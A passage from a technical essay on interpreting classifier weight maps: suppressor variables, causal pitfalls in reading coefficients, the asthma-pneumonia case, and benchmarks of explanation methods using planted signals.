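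Neighbouring points in the brain are very strongly correlated, so the method in that paper merges them into clusters before testing. Since the choice of clusters is arbitrary, the method repeats the analysis with different clusters and combines the results. A significant result therefore applies to a neighbourhood rather than to a specific point within it.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Can a suppressor pass? |
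|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, or the formula that replaces them | The labels are unrelated to all the features | Yes |
| Bootstrap | This weight would average zero over new samples | Yes |
| Desparsified lasso | This feature adds nothing once the others are known | Yes |
| Each feature tested alone | This feature has the same mean in both classes | Only by chance |

For the desparsified lasso, a significant suppressor is a correct discovery, because it does improve the prediction. By the same logic, the test should miss an informative feature that adds nothing to the others, such as x₂ in the earlier table when the noise correlation was 0.5. A surgeon who wants to know which tissue carries a signal needs the last row of the table.

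### A stable map can still be wrong

Chen and colleagues give a short proof that repeatability is necessary for a correct map but cannot guarantee one. Let g be the correct map, f the map from one sample and f̄ the average map over all possible samples. Then

average of |g − f|² = |g − f̄|² + average of |f − f̄|²

because the deviations f − f̄ average zero and the cross term disappears. Comparing halves tells us about the last term only. A penalty strong enough to set every weight to zero would make that term vanish and give a perfectly repeatable map of nothing.

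Their example of a misleading weight has the same structure as the heartbeat example, with head motion as the distractor. One connection equals a child's test score minus the motion, a second measures only the motion, and both get a weight of 1. Any reasonably large sample will give the same weights, and both will be significant under every test in the first three rows of the table.

Tian and Zalesky suggest comparing maps from independent datasets collected at different sites, which is a stricter test than splitting one dataset. It can expose a suppressor if the noise differs between sites. In the heartbeat example, a second laboratory whose second electrode picked up the heartbeat at half strength would get the weights (1, −2) instead of (1, −1), and the difference would be a warning. Chen and colleagues' division by site offers some protection against the quirks of a particular scanner.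 But children move their heads at every site, so a connection that reflects only motion could get much the same weight in both halves.

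## Does a large weight mean that the feature causes the outcome?

A large weight does not show that the feature causes the outcome. A weight is how much the classifier's score changes per unit change in one input. A feature is a cause only if changing the thing it measures would change the outcome. A weight map can therefore be stable, statistically significant and right about where the information lies without showing what to change to affect the outcome.

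### Editing a number and changing the world

In the heartbeat example, the features were x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, with weights (1, −1), where s is the brain signal and d is the heartbeat. Suppose the patient looks at pictures from two classes, faces and houses. The table compares three changes of two units each.

| What changes | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Picture the patient saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds 2 to x₂ in the data file | 0 | +2 | −2 | Same |
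| The heartbeat's voltage rises by 2 | +2 | +2 | 0 | Same |
| The brain signal rises by 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 | Same |

The weight of −1 on x₂ correctly predicts only the first row. A stronger heartbeat changes both features, and the two changes cancel. Stimulating the tissue under the first electrode could change the classifier's output but not the picture, because the picture caused the signal.

In practice, x₂ may never change alone, because the heartbeat reaches both electrodes. It would take something like a fault in the second electrode. Changing x₂ from +3 to −3 while x₁ stays at +4 gives a score of 7, but no row of the original table has that combination. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this an "out-of-distribution" problem. A linear classifier returns a score for any numbers, including ones on which nobody has tested it.

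Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, formalize the distinction with separate symbols for an object's true features and the numbers fed into the algorithm. These inputs cause the output because the algorithm computes the output from them. The interventional Shapley values from the earlier section on units and preprocessing require no other causal knowledge. Despite their name, they carry no information about causes outside the computer.

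### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. If we want to know whether X causes Y, a third variable can mislead us from three positions:

```
confounder        mediator          collider

X ← Z → Y         X → M → Y         X → C ← Y
```

For a numerical version, let each variable be the sum of the variables with arrows into it, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Least squares then gives X these weights for predicting Y:

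| Third variable | True effect of X on Y | Weight of X alone | Weight of X with the third variable in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder Z | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mediator M | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Collider C | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

A *confounder* affects both X and Y, so X can get a weight without causing Y. A confounder can also hide a real cause. Suppose X raises Y by 1 per unit, Z lowers Y by 2 per unit, and Z is on average half a unit higher for each additional unit of X. A model that uses X alone would then give it a weight of zero. Confounded features can be useful for prediction as long as the association holds. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs and trained neural networks to tell the animals apart. On new photographs with the same imbalance, the networks ranked a random dog and a random cat in the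 right order 92% of the time. When half of each class had the watermark, this fell to 79%.

A feature that causes the outcome can get a small weight if the model also includes a *mediator*, a variable through which the feature affects the outcome. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where gender may influence which department people apply to, and the department influences their chances of admission. If the model includes the department, the weight of gender excludes any effect of gender through that choice.

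A *collider* is an effect of both X and Y, and including it in the regression creates an association between them. The negative weight on breakfast in the diabetes example arose this way. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives an example of a regression where the true effect is 0.20. Adding a collider changes the coefficient to −0.19, and the collider itself gets a coefficient of 0.81, although it is a consequence of the outcome.

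A collider can also produce a misleading weight without being a feature, if it determines which cases are in the data. Suppose that two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of people and that a hospital admits everyone with either disease and nobody else. Every patient without the second disease must have the first, but only 10% of patients with the second disease also have the first. A classifier trained on this hospital's patients to detect the first disease would therefore give the second a large negative weight. The weight map would not show that the admission policy had produced this weight.

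Adding the third variable removes X's weight in both of the first two rows of the table, but X causes Y only in the second. Collecting more data would not distinguish these cases. If the noise is Gaussian, a confounder M that affects both X and Y, with X = 0.5M plus noise of variance 0.5, could also have produced the mediator's data, because all variances and covariances would be the same.

### When a coefficient equals an effect

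Write the outcome as Y = βX + r, where β is the total effect of X and r is everything else that affects Y. Let e be the part of X that the other features in the model do not predict. By the formula from the section on correlated features, the least-squares weight is Cov(Y, e)/Var(e). Since Cov(X, e) equals Var(e), this becomes

weight of X = β + Cov(r, e)/Var(e)

The last term is the bias. It is 0.5 for the omitted confounder, −1 for the included mediator and −0.5 for the included collider. The weight equals the effect if the unpredicted part of X is unrelated to everything else that affects Y, which in practice requires the following:

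- Y does not influence X.
- The model includes enough variables to block every back-door path, meaning a path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X and creates an association between them.
- The model includes no mediator, if the total effect is wanted, and no collider that opens a new path. The selection of cases doesn't depend on a collider either.
- The effect is linear, the measurements are accurate, and the sample is large enough to fit the model without a penalty.

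An experimenter who assigns X by tossing a coin meets the first two conditions, because nothing else then influences X. Without randomisation, the second condition usually rests on a judgement that no important confounder is missing. When the third condition fails, the result can be collider bias, which *Regression and Causality* (2020) offers as an explanation of why several studies found less pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, among women who smoked more.

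Logistic weights also shrink with unexplained variation, so they can differ between two models that are both free of confounding.

### Reading every row of a regression table

These conditions apply to one feature at a time. Epidemiologists often choose covariates to isolate the effect of one exposure, then print all the coefficients in a single table, usually the second in the article. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake of reading all these coefficients the same way.

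In their example, a model predicts stroke from HIV infection, smoking and age. Age influences smoking, both influence the chance of infection, and all three influence stroke. The coefficient of HIV is then its total effect on stroke. The coefficient of smoking leaves out any effect through HIV, and the coefficient of age leaves out any effect through smoking or HIV. If an unmeasured factor also affects both smoking and stroke, the coefficient of HIV is still correct, but the coefficient of smoking is confounded. The coefficient of age is biased too, because smoking is a collider between age and the unmeasured factor. The researcher cannot avoid this by dropping smoking from the model, because the HIV estimate has to be adjusted for smoking.

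Hünermund and Louw (2020), in *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis*, found that 340 of 724 papers with regression models in two management journals (47%) interpreted such secondary coefficients. Reviewers had also asked Hünermund and Louw to interpret them.

Hünermund and Louw also simulated 1,000 cases in which a control variable z₁ affects the treatment x, which affects the outcome. A second variable, z₂, correlates with z₁ and affects the outcome directly. In a model with x and z₁, the weight is 0.97 for x, close to its true effect of 1, and 0.54 for z₁. Adding z₂ lowers the weight for z₁ to −0.02. Zero is the true direct effect of z₁, although Hünermund and Louw call it the true causal effect. Raising z₁ by one unit raises x by one unit and therefore the outcome by one, so the total effect of z₁ is 1, which neither regression gives as its weight.

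*The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial from the makers of the causal diagram tool DAGitty, concludes that we can usually interpret at most one coefficient per regression as a total effect. Exceptions include experiments that randomise several treatments independently. Hünermund and Louw would leave the control coefficients out of the regression table. Westreich and Greenland suggest fitting a separate model for each effect of interest, which is more work but gives readers more to use.

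A weight map is an extreme case of such a table, because it may have 100,000 rows and nobody chose the features to isolate any one feature's effect. Brain regions influence one another, so each voxel may be a mediator for some voxels and a collider for others.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one method learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk. Logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight.

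The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. A hospital that used the model to send asthmatic patients home would have denied them the treatment that made them look low-risk.

Suppose that ordinary care leaves asthmatic patients with a 20% risk of death and other patients with 10%, and that intensive care cuts the asthmatic patients' risk to 5%. If 90% of the asthmatic patients get intensive care, their death rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. Asthma lowers the death rate in this hospital, as long as the hospital keeps its policy, because it leads to intensive care, a mediator with a strong protective effect. The negative weight is therefore reasonable for predicting who dies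 under current care, but the doctors needed to know who would die at home.

Caruana and colleagues trained a newer model on 9,847 of the project's patients and found the same pattern. They found that chest pain and chronic lung disease also seemed to lower the risk, and suspected a similar reason. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in pneumonia records from 1989, the odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. A 20% reduction in the odds corresponds to a logistic weight of about −0.22 and would lower a patient's risk from 10% to 8.2%.

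The treatment explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues' data cannot confirm it, because the 46 features cover patients' history, examinations and tests but not treatment. Patient selection could also contribute. If doctors admit asthmatic patients with mild pneumonia but admit others only when they are seriously ill, admission is a collider, and asthma looks protective among hospital patients even if intensive care has no effect. Better evidence for the treatment mechanism comes from other conditions. In intensive-care records that include treatments, Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death falls once blood sodium passes 150 units, a dangerously high level above which doctors also give more water and electrolytes.

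The project chose logistic regression over more accurate neural networks because its researchers could see the asthma weight and change it to zero or a positive number. They could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. They correctly read the weight as a fact about the model. But neither the original weight nor the edited one estimates asthma patients' risk at home, and the weights on related features such as wheezing and chronic lung disease may still reflect part of the same pattern.

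### What brain recordings allow us to infer

An experimenter can randomise the pictures people see but not the movements they choose to make. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) therefore distinguishes experiments in which a stimulus comes before the brain activity from those in which the activity comes before a response.

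They also use two tests of relevance. A feature is relevant for encoding if it varies with the experimental condition when considered alone. It is relevant for decoding if removing it makes the best possible classifier worse, given all the other features. Their rules combine as follows:

| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | Stimulus before activity | Activity before response |
|---|---|---|---|
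| Yes | Not tested | Effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes or no | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect only | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Context | Context |
| No | No | Neither effect nor context | Neither cause nor context |

"Context" is their term for features that help decoding only by accounting for other variation in the brain, as suppressors do. "Direct" means the effect does not pass through any other measured feature, so a direct effect can become indirect when a researcher adds a sensor.

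The top left entry is the strongest because randomisation rules out a common cause, and the brain activity comes too late to influence the stimulus. For a response such as a movement, a hidden process might cause both the measured activity and the response.

Decoding alone cannot show whether a stimulus affects a feature or whether a feature causes a response. In stimulus → X₁ ← X₂, X₂ helps decode the stimulus even though the stimulus does not affect it. In stimulus → X₁ → X₂, the stimulus does affect X₂, but X₂ adds nothing once X₁ is known. Similarly, in X₂ → X₁ → response, X₂ is a cause of the response but adds nothing to decoding it once X₁ is known.

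A weight map is weaker evidence than this decoding test, because the penalty used in training partly decides which features get a weight.

The rules also assume "faithfulness", which means that variables are never unrelated just because two influences cancel. In the earlier table of two informative features, x₂ got a weight of zero at a noise correlation of 0.5. We would get exactly those numbers if the stimulus changed x₁ and x₁ passed half of its value on to x₂, which would make x₂ an indirect effect. Faithfulness rules out another possibility, that the stimulus also affects x₂ directly and shared noise happens to bring its weight to zero. Weichwald and colleagues argue that exact cancellation is very unlikely in nature. But near-cancellation is enough to make a test on a few hundred trials give the wrong answer.

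Weichwald and colleagues tried the rules on EEG from 17 men who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. The features were the strength of the 8–14 Hz rhythm in six sources in the brain. All six varied with the instruction, so all were effects of it. Only two, in the areas for movement and vision, mattered for decoding. They concluded that the other four were only indirect effects, and that at least one of the two was a direct effect.

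The first conclusion is solid, but the one about indirect effects depends on treating a lack of evidence that a source is relevant to decoding as evidence that it is irrelevant. A source was judged irrelevant if its p-value was above 0.10, and one of the four sources had a p-value of 0.126. That source was relevant at the usual 0.05 level in three of the 17 men, where about one would be expected by chance.

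### Why patterns are not causes

An activation pattern is an encoding model, so under Weichwald and colleagues' rules, we can read it as a map of the stimulus's effects if the experimenter randomised the stimulus and all variables are jointly Gaussian. The justification for this reading comes from the experiment's design, because the conversion from weights to an activation pattern uses only weights and covariances, and a covariance doesn't show which variable affects the other.

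For responses, the pattern can be a worse guide to causes than the weights. Suppose X₁ drives both a movement and X₂, and X₂ has no influence on the movement. A decoder that uses only X₁ has weights of (1, 0), which happen to identify the cause. If the features are standardised and correlate at 0.7, the pattern is (1, 0.7), which wrongly suggests that stimulating X₂ might affect the movement. But if X₂ drove X₁ instead, stimulating X₂ would affect the movement, and the weights and pattern would be the same.

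Many of the studies in earlier sections compared groups such as pilots and other students, or children with and without dyslexia. Nobody assigned people to these groups at random, so even the top left entry of the table does not apply. A searchlight does not help either, because it also tests only whether activity varies with the condition.

### Adding causal knowledge to feature importance

Looking at one feature at a time avoids collider bias but misses information that features carry jointly. *cc-Shapley*, the 2026 proposal behind the breakfast example, tries to keep the joint information by changing how Shapley values treat the other features, which it calls the context. Ordinary observational values ask what a feature adds once we have *observed* the context. The new values ask what it adds once someone has *set* the context. For a feature X and a context S, the importance is

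E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where E is the expected outcome and do(S) means setting the features in S to given values and cutting them off from their usual causes. The method averages this difference over all possible contexts, with the usual Shapley weighting.

In the breakfast example, if someone sets a patient's glucose to 125, the reading no longer depends on diabetes or breakfast. Learning what the patient ate then tells us nothing about diabetes, so breakfast gets an importance of zero. Knowing breakfast still makes glucose a better predictor of diabetes. At a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 99.8% for a patient who ate no carbohydrate and below 0.01% for one who ate 100 units. The whole benefit of cancelling the noise now counts towards the importance of glucose.

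In a second artificial dataset, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values made it look protective because blood sugar measurements are colliders between body mass and the disease. The new values had the right sign, but so would a simple comparison of body mass in people with and without diabetes, which gives exactly the same importance in this case.

A high value still doesn't mean that the feature causes the outcome. In the breakfast example, the method gives glucose all the credit, although high glucose is an effect of diabetes, not a cause. The method allows such associations by design, because diagnosis nearly always means inferring a cause from its effects. According to *cc-Shapley*, an earlier method called do-Shapley, which also intervenes on the feature itself, gives both glucose and breakfast zero. Zero is correct if the question is what causes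 diabetes in this example. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also uses causal relations between the features, but it explains the model's output. It again gives breakfast a negative value, because the model uses breakfast.

All this requires a causal diagram of the features and the outcome, with no hidden common causes. Given the diagram, a researcher can estimate the strength of each arrow from data, but the formula has no definite answer without it. For example, the earlier data could come from either X → M → Y or X ← M → Y. When X = 1 and M = 1, the importance of M is 0.5 under the first diagram and 1 under the second. An algorithm worked out the diagram from the data in simulations of linear systems with non-Gaussian noise, but finding the diagram generally takes expert knowledge.

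The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. Each feature has 128 possible contexts when there are eight features and more than 500 million when there are 30, so researchers can't compute a whole-brain map unless they first merge the voxels into a few regions. In photographs, the same pixel may show a dog's eye in one picture and grass in the next, so no single diagram of causes among pixels fits every picture.

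## How well do weight maps do when the right answer is known?

Nobody knows for certain which features in a photograph or brain scan carry information about the class, so researchers test a map by adding an artificial signal to chosen features and checking whether the map highlights them. Haufe and colleagues did this with their simulated 8×8 grid of channels and found that activation patterns located the signal far better than weights did. Later benchmarks tested more explanation methods and led to debate about what the right answer is.

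### Finding a signal under a distractor

Wilming and colleagues reused the grid in 2022 as a set of tiny images. Each image was the sum of three layers:

image = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η

As in the original simulation, the signal a occupies the two left corners and the distractor d occupies the two upper corners. The class label y is +1 or −1, ρ is the distractor's random strength, and η is noise correlated between pixels. Any importance a map gives to the right half of the image is a mistake, because the signal never appears there.

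The researchers scaled the layers to the same overall size and then set the signal's share, λ₁, to 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08. The other two layers split the remainder equally. For each share, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained on 800 images from each. At a share of 0.08, logistic regression classified almost perfectly, even though the distractor was nearly six times as strong as the signal.

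They then compared the raw weights and the activation pattern with well-known methods for explaining any classifier. LIME fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of an image and uses that model's weights as the explanation. Permutation importance shuffles one pixel's values among the images and measures how much worse the classifier performs. Anchors searches for a few pixels that are enough to determine the prediction. SHAP estimates Shapley values, here in a version that takes correlations into account. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and deep Taylor decomposition pass the score back through a neural network and divide it among the inputs. PatternNet and PatternAttribution also work backwards through the network, but use activation patterns. FIRM measures how much the expected score varies with one pixel. For a linear model and Gaussian data, this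 gives the activation pattern in different units.

Three other methods for neural networks, gradients, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, did not need separate tests because they all return the plain weights when the model is linear.

The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel with signal gets a higher absolute value on the map than a randomly chosen pixel without signal. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

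| Method | No signal | Signal share 0.04 | Signal share 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Chance | High | Nearly perfect |
| Single-pixel correlation | Chance | Lower and more variable | Lower and more variable |
| SHAP, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition | Chance | Moderate | Moderate |
| LIME, permutation importance | Chance | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |

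A score of 0.6 means that a pixel without signal outranks a pixel with signal in 40% of pairs. LIME and permutation importance stayed at that level although the classifier kept improving. Permutation importance and LRP rated the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, as much more important than the lower left corner, which contains only the signal. The classifier needs the upper right corner to cancel the distractor, so shuffling a pixel there makes it perform much worse.

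The raw weights also marked the upper right corner, even when the signal was strongest. But they were far from the worst method. When Wilming and colleagues graded the neural-network methods on single images, the weights came third, behind PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Replacing a weight map with a more elaborate explanation may therefore give a worse guide to the signal.

In a harder version, the signal appeared only in the upper left corner, entirely under the distractor. The methods misled by suppressors became clearly less precise because the classifier had to rely more on the upper right corner.

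The activation pattern's success is less impressive than it looks in the table. The benchmark counts a pixel as correct if a is not zero there, and with enough data the activation pattern converges on a, up to scale, so it was bound to win. The same is true of the plain difference between the class averages. The other methods' scores are more informative because the design did not fix them in advance. PatternNet and PatternAttribution also did poorly at explaining single images. Their maps for a single image looked much the same as their maps for the whole dataset and hardly resembled the image they were supposed to explain.

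### T-shapes, L-shapes and edge detectors

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to problems that a linear classifier cannot solve. Their images contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four blocks, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- *Linear:* a T-shape or an L-shape, always in the same place, is added to the background.
- *Multiplicative:* the shape multiplies the background instead.
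- *Translations and rotations:* the shape can appear anywhere and at any angle.
- *XOR:* both shapes are always present. In one class, both are added to the background or both subtracted from it. In the other, one is added and one subtracted.

The background is white noise, smoothed white noise, or a real photograph. White noise is independent from pixel to pixel, but smoothing it makes neighbouring pixels correlate, so pixels beside a shape can act as suppressors.

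Only the linear task is a fair test of a weight map. In the third task, for example, the correct pixels differ from image to image, but a linear classifier has the same map for every image.

A row of seven pixels shows what smoothing does to the weights in such a task. Suppose that one class has a bar across the middle three pixels and the other has none. In the correlated case, the noise correlates at 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 between pixels two steps apart, and so on. The discriminant formula gives these weights, up to scale:

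| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights, independent noise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights, correlated noise | 0 | −0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Pattern, correlated noise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge filter applied to the bar | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The weights are exactly right when the noise is independent, but when it is correlated, the pixels just outside the bar get twice the weight of the pixel at its centre.

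*XAI-TRIS* grades maps with measures that are easy to apply to this row. If k pixels are correct, *precision* is the fraction of the k top-ranked pixels that are correct. In the correlated case, the three largest weights are at the two ends of the bar and one pixel outside it, so the precision is 2/3. *Earth mover's distance* treats the map as a heap of sand and measures how far the sand has to move, on average, to form the correct shape. Here the distance is 0.61 pixels, and dividing it by the longest possible distance, 6 pixels, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.90.

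A uniform map, with the same importance everywhere, scores 0.83 on this scale, so even a score that sounds excellent means little without a baseline.

Clark and colleagues included baselines that don't use the model. One is the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours. They found that popular methods often did not do significantly better than edge detectors or random maps, and that explanations could differ greatly between types of classifier trained on the same task.

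The seven-pixel row may explain why an edge detector competes so well with weights. As the correlation between neighbours approaches 1, the weights approach the last row of the table with the signs reversed. A classifier cancels smooth noise by comparing each pixel with its neighbours, and an edge detector makes the same comparison. So even correctly computed weights can look like an outline of the planted shape. But training can also detect a signal too faint to see in an individual image, which an edge filter would miss.

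The whitening experiments described earlier used this benchmark, and *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* confirms that smoothing the background lowers precision on average.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

If edge detectors do about as well as explanation methods, the methods may mostly respond to whatever is conspicuous in an image. Clark and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (February 2026), training convolutional neural networks to classify pictures using 4,800 of cats and 4,800 of dogs. A watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third, so it helped distinguish cats from dogs only in the first. For each condition, they trained five networks on each of five random splits of the data.

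They then explained the networks' outputs for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. Their measure is the average importance of the watermark's pixels divided by the average importance of all pixels, so 1 means the watermark's area has only average importance. The table gives the results on cat pictures for Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up a network's gradients along a path from a black image to the actual picture.

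| Watermark in training | Test picture with watermark | Same picture without |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| 50% of each | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Never | 2.44 | 1.17 |
| Laplace filter (no model) | 1.79 | 1.07 |

A value of 1.89 means that the watermark, which covers 12% of the picture, gets 23% of the importance. A user who saw this would probably conclude that the network had learned to rely on the watermark, and would conclude the same about the second network, for which the watermark was unrelated to the class, and the third, which was trained without watermarks. Across the five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the measure. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2% or 3%.

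The third condition is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems. The networks that had never seen a watermark had an AUROC of 90% on clean pictures but only 85% when 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had one. The watermark evidently affected their classifications, so a map that highlights it may be correct. The balanced condition is stronger evidence against the maps, because those networks did about equally well on all three kinds of test picture, yet their maps looked almost the same as those of the networks that relied on the watermark.

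The best evidence comes from a repeat of the experiment in which Clark and colleagues coded black as 1 and white as 0. This changes nothing in the pictures, and accuracy stayed about the same. But in the first two conditions, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and one of the two versions of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave it more.

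In a second experiment, whole photographs of animals and vehicles were darkened or lightened. Every method except Deconvolution assigned more importance to the lightness channel in lighter pictures, whether or not lightness had been informative in training.

None of these models was linear. A linear model's weight map is the same for every picture, so it cannot respond to a watermark in a test picture. The products of weight and pixel value can, and for a linear model they are exactly what Integrated Gradients gives with a black starting image. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 0.1 and a watermark raises its brightness from 0.4 to 0.8. Its product doubles, from 0.04 to 0.08. If the colours are reversed, the weight becomes −0.1 and the value falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so the size of the product drops from 0.06 to 0.02. The watermark makes the pixel look twice as important under one coding and a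 third as important under the other, although the classifier is the same.

Measuring each pixel from its mean makes the two codings agree, but a watermark that is rare in training would still stand out, because it is far from the mean.

### What counts as a correct map?

Most of these benchmarks treat marking a suppressor as a mistake. Wilming and colleagues justify this by defining a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the class on its own. They also describe a rival standard, by which a feature is important if it influences the model's decision. In a linear model, those are the features whose weights are clearly different from zero, so a weight map is correct by definition.

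The two standards disagree about the second electrode in the heartbeat example:

| | Electrode 1 (signal and heartbeat) | Electrode 2 (heartbeat only) |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the class | Yes | No |
| Used by the classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

The first argument for requiring marked features to be related to the class is that people read maps that way. If a map highlights a brain region as important for predicting a disease, neurologists will discuss the region as a correlate of the disease, or even a cause, whatever the caption says about the model. A researcher can also test for this relation on the data without trusting any model. Wilming and colleagues argue that it is misleading to ask what would happen if only a suppressor changed, because it is correlated with the features it corrects and cannot vary independently of them. Even a doctor who knows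 that a suppressor is unrelated to the disease may see it near the top of the list, wrongly decide that the model is untrustworthy, and discard a good diagnostic tool.

Defenders of the other standard can reply that a map of a classifier should describe the classifier. If electrode 2 comes loose and reads zero, the score becomes x₁ and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. If a new amplifier doubles the reading of electrode 2, the score becomes s − d and accuracy also falls to 50%. An engineer who had seen only the pattern (1, 0) would expect neither failure. Under a standard that depends only on the data, the right answer is the same for an excellent classifier and a broken one, so it cannot explain what either does.

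I​n my reading of the two cases there is no real contradiction.

The right standard depends on what the reader of the map wants to know. Someone who wants to know where the signal is, such as a surgeon or a scientist looking for a marker of disease, needs the features that are related to the class. But finding out which sensor a device can do without, or what would make the device fail, requires knowing which features the classifier uses.

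A watermark is a shortcut only if it is related to the class and the model uses it, so detecting a shortcut requires checking both. If the watermark is on half of the dog images and half of the cat images, a model may use it only to subtract it from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues point out that "correcting" such a model would be unnecessary and could make it less accurate.

Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that meet both standards. This removes pure suppressors, but an informative feature can still get its weight because it cancels noise. In the earlier table of two informative features, x₂ was higher in the positive class but had a negative weight when the noise correlation was 0.8. x₂ would meet both standards, but a reader could still misunderstand its role.

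The XOR task shows a gap in the first standard. Where the two shapes don't overlap, a pixel of the T is as likely to be raised as lowered in both classes, so by itself it is unrelated to the class. *XAI-TRIS* still counts it as correct, which is sensible because the shapes are all there is to find. But a suppressor is also uninformative alone and informative in combination, so a benchmark needs another rule to accept the T's pixels and reject suppressors. *cc-Shapley* would take this rule from causal knowledge.

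### The choice of noise decides the ranking

A benchmark designer's choice of noise can decide which method wins. In the seven-pixel row, patterns beat weights if the noise is correlated, but the two tie if it is independent. Weights won in the earlier example of a heavily penalised classifier, where they were correctly (1, 0) while the pattern wrongly included the suppressor. This could not happen in the 2022 benchmark, which used logistic regression without a penalty.

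The methods have also ranked differently when tested on signals planted in real recordings. In Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda's intracranial data, weights usually located the signal fairly well, while separate tests of each channel missed many active channels when the signal was weak. Wilming and colleagues say that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

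The planted signal can also be unrealistic. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* used brain scans with artificial lesions, which have more natural shapes than tetrominoes and lie on real anatomy. But Clark and colleagues warn that inserted lesions may stand out visually, in which case a method that merely responds to conspicuous features would score well. They call for planted features that match the brightness and contrast of their surroundings.

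### Planting a signal in real data

Wilming and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run simulations with realistic data from their own field. A researcher who has finished an analysis can do this with little extra work, because the real recordings supply the noise.

The first step is to remove the real difference between the classes. The researcher can take cases from one class only, such as the healthy volunteers, and give them random labels of +1 and −1. If each person contributed many scans and the real study compares people, all scans from one person need the same label. Next comes a shape a, which is zero except at the chosen features, and a strength t. Each case then becomes

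new x = x + t·y·a

This should happen before any smoothing, standardising or feature selection, so that the planted signal goes through the same steps as a real one.

The strength matters because an easy signal makes every map look good. For Gaussian noise with covariance Σ and equally large classes, the best possible accuracy is

Φ(t·√(aᵀΣ⁻¹a))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. In the two-feature example with a = (1, 0), the square root is 1.54. An accuracy of 80% requires a z of 0.84, so t should be about 0.55. With many features and few cases, a trained classifier will fall short of this limit, and it is simpler to raise t until the accuracy on new cases matches that of the real study.

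The researcher then trains the classifier exactly as before, makes the map and counts how many of the top-ranked features are planted ones. This count should be compared with the counts for a random map, the difference between the class means and, for images, an edge filter. Repeating the test with t = 0 shows what the map looks like when no signal is planted. Repeating it with new labels, places and sizes shows where the method fails. A region that keeps getting large weights when the signal is elsewhere probably contains a suppressor.

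Suppose that, on average over 200 repetitions, six of the ten highest-ranked voxels are planted ones when the signal fills a compact region, but only two when it is scattered. A list of ten voxels from the real study would then deserve some trust if there is independent reason to expect a compact signal, and very little otherwise. Both figures apply only if the real difference between the classes is a constant shift in the same voxels for everyone. For a disease that changes how regions vary together, or that affects different places in different patients, the planted signal would have to do the same.

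## What can be tested when the right answer is unknown?

A planted signal tests a mapping method on data like the real data, but it cannot show whether a particular map of the real classes is right. Researchers can test that map directly if they first decide which reading they mean. Disturbing a feature without retraining the classifier tests the model reading. Retraining without the feature tests whether it adds information beyond the other features, and examining the feature alone tests whether it carries information by itself. None of these checks tests the causal reading, because they don't change anything in the world.

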